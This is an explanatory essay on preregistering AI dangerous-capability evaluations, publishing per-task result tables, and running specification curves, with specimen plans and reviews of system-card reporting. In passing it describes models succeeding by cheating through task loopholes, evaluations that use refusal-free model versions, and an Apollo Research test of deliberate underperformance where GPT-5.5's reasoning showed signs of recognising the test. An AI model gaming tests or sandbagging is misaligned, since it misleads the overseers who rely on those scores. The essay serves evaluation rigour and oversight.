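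Whenever a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether the effect recurred on the next model released. It disappeared in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the peer reviews and in 32 of 44 (73%) for the food logs. They also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven false effects found on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six disappeared on Grok 4.20.

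Four of the 11 Grok 4.20 configurations produced a false effect on at least one of the two questions, so a researcher who waited for the release and then searched would have found one. Committing beforehand protected against this without hiding real differences. When the team built a true effect into the food logs, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did. The median wait between filing on a random date and the next release was 10.3 days.

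The food-log figures should be read cautiously because the 53% threshold is low for 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach it about 31% of the time. Across all the valid results in the published table, 44 of 184 (24%) reached the threshold. A configuration that had reached it on one model did so on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), hardly more often than any other configuration. Most of these false effects therefore look like luck, and any fresh test tends to remove them.

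A setting with a real and lasting effect on scores would also affect the next model. If a developer wanted low scores and registered a plain harness with a small token budget, its next model would score low too, and the result would appear free of selection because the plan was fixed in advance. Thomas and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They tested two yes-or-no questions and acknowledge that other tasks may behave differently.

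Developers would also have to file their plans at a different time, before testing the first checkpoint of a new model, because they can query their own checkpoints long before release. An outside evaluator would file before receiving access. Neither would have to wait for an eligible model, since each already knows which model it will test next.

### A specimen plan

The hypothetical plan below is for a hacking test meant to show that a model stays below a capability threshold. The evaluator has 90 challenges and uses 30 for development, leaving 60 for the test.

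| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model | The checkpoint for release, by its identifier, in a version trained not to refuse. If the developer releases a later checkpoint, repeat the test on it. |
| Tasks | The 60 test challenges, listed by name and version. Nobody runs the model on them before the test. |
| Attempts and metric | *n* = 16 per challenge. The main figure is pass@12 by the standard estimator, averaged over challenges. Pass@1 appears beside it. |
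| Harness | Version number, tools and verbatim prompts, frozen on a stated date, with the number of alternatives tried in development. |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt at the highest reasoning effort. If over 5% of successes come in the last 10 million tokens, run again at 100 million and report both. |
| Grader | A program that checks for the exact flag. Two reviewers who don't know the total score read every successful attempt for cheating. |
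| Cheating | Close the loophole and rerun all 16 attempts at that challenge. If that is impossible, count the cheated attempts as successes and also report the score with them as failures. |
| Refusals | Rerun once. Leave out a second refusal and compute pass@12 from the remaining attempts. If fewer than 12 remain, count the challenge as solved. |
| Crashes | Rerun any attempt whose server log shows a fault, whether it succeeded or failed. |
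| Exclusions | Drop a challenge only if its reference solution no longer works. Report the lowest and highest scores that the dropped challenges allow. |
| Threshold rule | The test supports "below the threshold" only if the upper end of the 95% interval for pass@12 is under 50%. |
| Departures | A dated log of each change, the reason, and which scores the team had seen. Report the planned figure beside the changed one. |
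| Publication | Publish every planned figure, whatever it shows. |

The cheating rule is the reverse of METR's because the purpose of this test is to rule a skill out.

The threshold rule is demanding with only 60 challenges. In the noisiest case, where the model either always solves a given challenge or never does, it could solve at most 22 (37%) and still meet the rule. A model whose true score on such challenges was 50% would wrongly meet it about 3% of the time. But a model with a true score of 40%, safely below the threshold, would meet it only about 35% of the time. With 240 challenges, that chance would rise to about 87%. Calculating these chances before the test shows whether the test can support the reassuring conclusion.

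Parts of such a plan are already in use. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds before testing, and Gringras preregistered the comparison of harnesses on safety benchmarks. The full specimen plan goes further than either, binding a developer on everything from the list of tasks to publication.

### Elicitation that adapts to the model

The main objection to a fixed plan is that evaluators learn what a model can do by watching it fail. They see it forget its notes or ignore a useful tool, and they change the harness. They can't list those changes before seeing the model work. OpenAI found the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games only after Sol had done badly. If a plan had ruled out the change, the lower score would have stood. Underestimating a dangerous skill by that much could do more harm than a good deal of analytic flexibility.

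Evaluators can adapt the harness as often as they like on separate development tasks, then freeze it and run the test tasks once. Any advantage the harness gained by luck in development won't carry over to the new tasks, but real improvements will. Vaccaro's template allows for this with staged plans. The evaluator first files the tasks, the grading rules, the threshold and decision rules for later stages, such as moving to a reserve set of harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. The evaluator files the frozen harness once development ends.

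Those decision rules should include one for when development ends. Otherwise a team that hopes for a low score can stop improving the harness while the score is still comfortably low. The team could commit, for example, to continuing until three successive changes have each added less than two points on the development tasks.

Splitting the tasks into development and test sets makes the final score less precise. If OpenAI had set aside half of its 63 harder hacking challenges for development, the standard error of a score near 50% would have risen from about 6 percentage points to 9. The test tasks may also expose a fault that never appeared in development, like those behind o1's spurious failures in METR's tests, and it would distort the score because the frozen harness could not be fixed.

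Labelling later analyses as exploratory deals with much of that problem. When the planned run exposes a fault, the team reports the planned score, repairs the harness, runs the test again and publishes the second score as exploratory. An exploratory result that shows danger should still count immediately, because a working attack is real however the team found it. A lower score produced by a change should not replace the planned score until the team has confirmed it on new tasks.

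This rule deliberately favours higher scores, so it produces more false alarms, as happens when a team reruns only the evaluations that score below a threshold. A developer may reasonably accept the extra false alarms when deciding whether to add safeguards, but not when claiming that one model is more capable than another.

Developers have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a detailed plan could reveal private tasks or give attackers a well-tuned harness. They could instead leave a sealed plan with a third party that records the date and opens the plan when the system card is published. Similarly, the Open Science Framework already lets researchers keep a plan private for a limited time and then makes it public, as Thomas and colleagues note.

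A developer could abuse sealed plans by filing several and opening only the one that turned out well. If each of ten plans had an independent 5% chance of producing the result the developer wanted, at least one would do so about 40% of the time. The third party would therefore have to publish how many plans it holds for each model. The registry AsPredicted already flags and blocks near-duplicate plans. The third party would also need the right to speak without the developer's consent, which METR did not have when it reported on Sol.

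None of these arrangements can guarantee that a team tried hard enough during development. The team can record in its plan the hours spent, the harnesses tried and the rule for stopping, so that a reviewer can judge whether the effort resembles that of a determined attacker. If the reviewer thinks it doesn't, a low score on the test tasks remains weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, even if the team followed its plan exactly.

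## Full result tables, all attempts and sensitivity analysis

Even with an analysis plan, readers can check a published figure only if they can recompute it. To do that, they need the number of attempts and successes at each task, the rule that defined a success, and a list of the tasks and attempts the team left out, with the reasons. They also need the results for every setting the team tried, because the published figure may be the best or worst of several.

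### A specimen table

Suppose a hacking test has five tasks and an indicative threshold of 50% pass@5. The evaluator aims for ten valid attempts at each task, using one model version, one harness and one token limit.

| Task | Attempts started | Left out, with reason | Attempts counted | Successes by permitted means | Successes by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | none | 10 | 10 | 0 |
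| B | 10 | none | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 2 (server crash) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 10 | none | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 0 | whole task (would not install) | 0 | – | – |

If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rates on the four tasks that ran are 100%, 40%, 10% and 0%, which gives an average pass@1 of 37.5%. For pass@5, the standard estimator takes all 252 ways of choosing five attempts from ten and calculates the share that include at least one success. Half include the single success on Task C, so that task scores 50%. Only six include none of the four successes on Task B, so that task scores 97.6%. The average pass@5 over the four tasks is 61.9%.

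Task E could move that average across the threshold. Over all five tasks, pass@5 is 49.5% if the model would always have failed Task E and 69.5% if it would always have solved it. For pass@1, the bounds are 30% and 50%. Counting the cheated attempts at Task D as successes raises pass@5 on the other four tasks from 61.9% to 84.8%.

If a developer reported only that the model succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts, readers could calculate pass@1 but not pass@5, which depends on how the successes were spread across the four tasks. If all four tasks had been equally hard, the same total would imply a pass@5 of about 90%.

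Readers can also estimate the precision. If the four tasks are a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the 61.9% is about 24 points, so the test is too small to support any conclusion about a 50% threshold. A real test needs more tasks, but a table with 60 rows still fits on a page or two.

### Answer keys, exclusions and settings

Success counts are hard to interpret without the grading rule, which includes the answer key. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, kept the outputs of a privacy test fixed and changed only the key. The score of one output moved by 4.95 points overall and by 7.55 points in the worst of six languages. The cause was an undocumented default that usually kept one annotator's labels when nobody had settled a disagreement. The key was therefore partly a copy of one of the outputs it was meant to grade.

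For exclusions, Gringras gives a good model to follow. The safety study started with 62,808 records and removed 2,696 of them:

- 625 empty responses
- 5 responses that the grading model could not score
- 2,000 responses from the wrong version of Gemini
- 66 responses whose stored prompt belonged to another question

That leaves the 60,112 answers that Gringras analysed, a figure anyone can check by subtraction. Gringras reports that 519 of the empty responses had reached the output limit. Responses that reach the limit may not be a random sample, but empty responses make up only 1% of the records, so they could hardly have changed the overall average.

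Some evaluators go further and release every scored answer. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models support language teaching, ran nine models three times each on 1,000 tasks and promises to publish all 27,000 scored runs. It also reports scores under alternative rules, including one that adjusts for length and one that keeps only the 504 tasks whose grading criteria expert practitioners had confirmed. On a "hard" subset of 267 tasks, scores fall by 12 to 15 points, but the ranking of the models stays the same. Some of that drop results from how the subset was chosen, since it consists of tasks on which the three best models had all scored below 80%.

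### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A sensitivity analysis shows how a result changes when the analyst makes a different defensible choice. A multiverse analysis does this for every combination of choices. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) brought the method from psychology into research on algorithmic fairness, using a model that predicts who has public health coverage. The same model could get very different fairness scores depending on how it was evaluated.

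For the specimen test, a multiverse analysis takes five steps:

1. State the question so that every combination answers it. The threshold applies to pass@5, so *k* stays at 5 throughout.
2. List the open choices and their defensible options. Cheated successes can count as successes or failures. Crashed attempts can count as failures or stay out. Task E can stay out, count as failed or count as solved.
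3. Compute the score for all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and plot them. This is a specification curve, and a grid beneath it marks the options behind each point.
5. Compare the curve with the threshold and look for the options that decide which side a score falls on.

The table below is the specification curve for the specimen test, turned on its side.

| Pass@5 | Cheated successes | Crashed attempts | Task E |
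|---|---|---|---|
| 47.9% | failures | failures | failed |
| 49.5% | failures | left out | failed |
| 59.8% | failures | failures | left out |
| 61.9% | failures | left out | left out |
| 66.2% | successes | failures | failed |
| 67.9% | successes | left out | failed |
| 67.9% | failures | failures | solved |
| 69.5% | failures | left out | solved |
| 82.7% | successes | failures | left out |
| 84.8% | successes | left out | left out |
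| 86.2% | successes | failures | solved |
| 87.9% | successes | left out | solved |

Ten of the twelve scores are above 50%. Both exceptions come from counting cheating as failure and assuming that the model would have failed Task E. The crash rule never changes a score by more than about two points, so the choice of rule matters little. Before relying on this test to rule out the skill, a developer would have to get Task E running and close the loophole in Task D.

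The share of scores above the threshold depends on which options the analyst lists, so it is not a probability. If the team judged it indefensible to count cheated successes as successes, six combinations would remain, and the share above the threshold would fall from 83% to 67% with no change in the model. A team can therefore bias a multiverse analysis by adding or omitting options, just as it can bias a single score, and in both cases it can guard against this by settling the options before seeing results.

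Researchers in other fields have used the method to expose findings that depended on one unusual combination of analytic choices. One study claimed that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Other researchers reanalyzed its data with thousands of plausible models and found that the original estimate was an extreme outlier.

Plotting ratios can also help developers keep absolute scores secret. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) contains specification curves for several empirical papers, with each estimate divided by the published one, so absolute values don't appear. A dashed line marks the published value, and a grid shows the three choices that most often overturned the result. A developer could similarly divide each score by the threshold, so that the threshold sits at 1 and readers can see how many defensible analyses cross it.

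Gringras applied specification curves to safety scores. The registered plan had 29 choices to vary, but the main curve varies only three: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat answers that the software could not read. The effect of the map-reduce harness was statistically significant in all 18 combinations, so the finding that safety scores fall under that harness does not depend on those three choices.

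Results are much less stable for a harness in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. The main analysis found a fall of 0.8 points, small enough to count as no meaningful difference. A wider exploratory curve varied nine choices and used five of the six models, and the harness significantly improved safety in 74.2% of its 384 combinations. Gringras points out that reporting any single combination would have hidden this. The plan lists more than three times as many choices as the wider curve covers, so the curve gives only a lower bound on how much the result can vary.

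### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues built STREAM, their reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, on an earlier checklist. The three lead authors each extended the checklist independently, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also scored two recent reports with a nearly finished version to check whether their grades were similar.

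The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, model performance, comparison with a baseline, and interpretation. A report earns 1 point for a criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for one it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise. Several criteria bear directly on selective choice:

| Choice | What earns full credit |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The number the model attempted, the number in the original test, and how the team chose any subset |
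| Model version | Which version the team tested, and an estimate of how its ability differs from the released one |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, harness, sampling strategy such as best of *N*, and limits on tokens or time |
| Refusals | Which safeguards were active and how hard the team tried to get around them |
| Statistics | Suitable figures such as the mean or maximum with a reason for the choice, an interval, and the number of evaluation runs |
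| Other conditions | Results under major alternative settings, or an explanation of why there are none |
| Conclusions | The results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the team registered them beforehand |

In an invented example, the row on other conditions gives a model's mean score as 47.3% under standard elicitation, 52.6% with extra software support, and 63.7% with a larger budget and the best of five answers. Readers who saw only the first score would not know that a more determined user could raise it by about 16 points.

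STREAM does not require developers to report attempts and successes for each task, and it encourages but does not require a plot of all the runs. A developer can also earn full credit without testing other settings if it explains why. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can meet the standard even if its tests or risk judgements are highly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to notice.

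### Three reports against the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. They were grading against criteria they had helped write, but they sent each company its grades and considered any objections.

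Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the reports did collectively. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biorisk questions. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

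The most poorly reported items included example questions, detailed descriptions of elicitation, and conditions that would have overturned the conclusion. For instance, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example question, so readers can't tell whether it tests recall of facts or the ability to plan.

A test's format can also hide progress. On a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had no recommended format to follow at the time, but it could have added a sentence warning readers that equal scores in the easier format might not mean equal ability.

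Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed since. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) also found detailed safety sections in later documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, though scope and depth differed greatly between developers. Even with more detail, readers can't always recompute a figure. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card refers to a "best set" of attempts, but the term is ambiguous.

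### Evaluation Cards and OpenAI's reporting list

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used software to look for the same gaps. They gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and matched different names for the same model or test. For each result, the software flags whether the settings needed to rerun the test are present, how complete the documentation is, who reported it, and whether different reports of the result are comparable.

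Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. These settings were the temperature and the maximum number of tokens and, for tests in which the model acts over many steps, also the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained none of these settings, while outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

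These percentages cover records collected from evaluation software, leaderboards and contributors, so a setting mentioned only in the text of a system card may count as missing. Even so, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation fields filled in, and the field for a preregistration link was always empty.

Ghosh and colleagues also found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric. In 94, the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those gaps are probably noise, because the same threshold was used for small and large tests. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether a gap comes from noise or from a different harness or budget.

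OpenAI published its own list in May 2026, as part of its playbook for outside evaluators. It asks them to report:

- the claim that the test supports (a comparison, an estimate of maximum ability or a test of safeguards)
- what the tasks measure
- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including turns, tokens, attempts and retries, time and cost
- the elicitation methods
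- checks for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance, with their effect on the score

An evaluator who followed the list would answer many of the questions that system cards leave open. But the list doesn't include results on each task or settings that the evaluator tried and abandoned, and OpenAI allows the details to be limited by security and confidentiality concerns. OpenAI has not always followed the list itself. Its later description of GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking contests omits the number of attempts.

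### From results to a safety claim

Even a complete table doesn't explain why a score means that a model is safe. That is the main complaint in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post about system cards from the same period. When reporting on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on three of the four reported biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why it still placed o3 below the High threshold, or which results would have changed that decision.

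AI Lab Watch found similar gaps in what OpenAI and Anthropic reported. OpenAI said its models did not succeed sufficiently on professional-level hacking challenges, but did not say what score would have been sufficient. Its research agent, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but did not say how many Opus 4 passed. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two.

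For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results and no human comparison. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. On the virology test, the experts answered a harder format than the model did, so that comparison favors the model. The added baseline does not prove that Gemini was dangerous, but it makes it much harder to accept a claim of safety without an explanation.

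AI Lab Watch also reports that Google DeepMind changed its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. If a table had listed every attempt, readers could have worked out both figures from the start.

The criticism is well supported for the documents it covers, though AI Lab Watch admits to cherry-picking its examples of poor elicitation. The criticism is also partly out of date, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card explains how its cybersecurity tests bear on the High level. Reed and colleagues suggest developers publish a set of results that would signal a higher level of risk. They don't want the set to be binding, because developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

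### Objections to full disclosure

Some results could help attackers. A table of counts is much less hazardous than the tasks themselves, since a row that records 4 successes in 10 attempts at task 17 contains no instructions. A label that names a particular kind of exploit might still help an attacker, so a developer could use random task numbers and broad categories. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave more sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then confirms in the report that it has checked them.

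Confidential review works only if the reviewer is allowed to publish unfavorable conclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the written policies of 12 companies, and all of them scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Anthropic scored highest on transparency about test results, at 77%, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft at 64% and Google DeepMind at 43%. The lowest score was 0%. The grades cover written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse.

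Developers also worry that publishing private tasks would let future models train on them. Complete transcripts carry that risk because they contain the questions and often the answers, but counts don't. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one example question poses much less risk than publishing a whole benchmark, and a developer can black out any dangerous details in that question. Outside reviewers could read the remaining transcripts in confidence.

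The extra work is a weak objection to publishing counts, because the evaluator already has them. McCaslin and colleagues asked AI companies about the burden and found that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria. The twelve scores in the specimen curve also needed no extra attempts. Testing other harnesses and budgets can be expensive. ARC Prize's bill for twelve scores was about $358,000. A developer could do this testing only for the tests that decide whether a model is above or below a threshold.

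A more practical problem is that readers can't digest hundreds of pages. Adding every attempt to a system card would make this worse, and readers could miss an important failure among thousands of rows. Ghosh and colleagues address this by showing the same record in two views. The research view lists missing settings and differences between reports, while the summary view gives plain statements for readers with little time, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

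A system card could use the same division, with the attempts in a machine-readable file and one line per test in the document. For the specimen test, the line would show a pass@5 of 61.9%, a range of 47.9% to 87.9% across twelve analyses, a threshold of 50%, four of five tasks run, and 40 of 42 attempts counted. The format has to be the same for every test and release, or the developer could choose which figures to leave out.

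### What a full table cannot reveal

A table contains only recorded runs, so it can leave out the discarded models and prompts that Vaccaro warns about. Developers can make such omissions easier to detect by having the harness number every run automatically, so that a jump from run 14 to run 19 shows that four are missing. But a run on a different copy of the software would not be numbered in that series. An outside evaluator who controls the servers could partly solve this problem, though the developer could still test its own checkpoints elsewhere.

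Counts also don't show why a model passed or failed. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it believed that high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised the test, versus 0% in the comparison condition. A table of right and wrong answers would have included only the reassuring result, so reviewers also need access to the reasoning.

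A complete record of a weak test can also support a wrong conclusion. AI Lab Watch reports that Meta used very poor elicitation in the tests it relied on to rule out dangerous hacking skills. When other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model apparently still lacked dangerous skills, but Meta's figures could not establish that. A full table of Meta's attempts would have recorded the failures accurately, but readers would still have needed results from another team's harness to learn that the model could solve the tasks.
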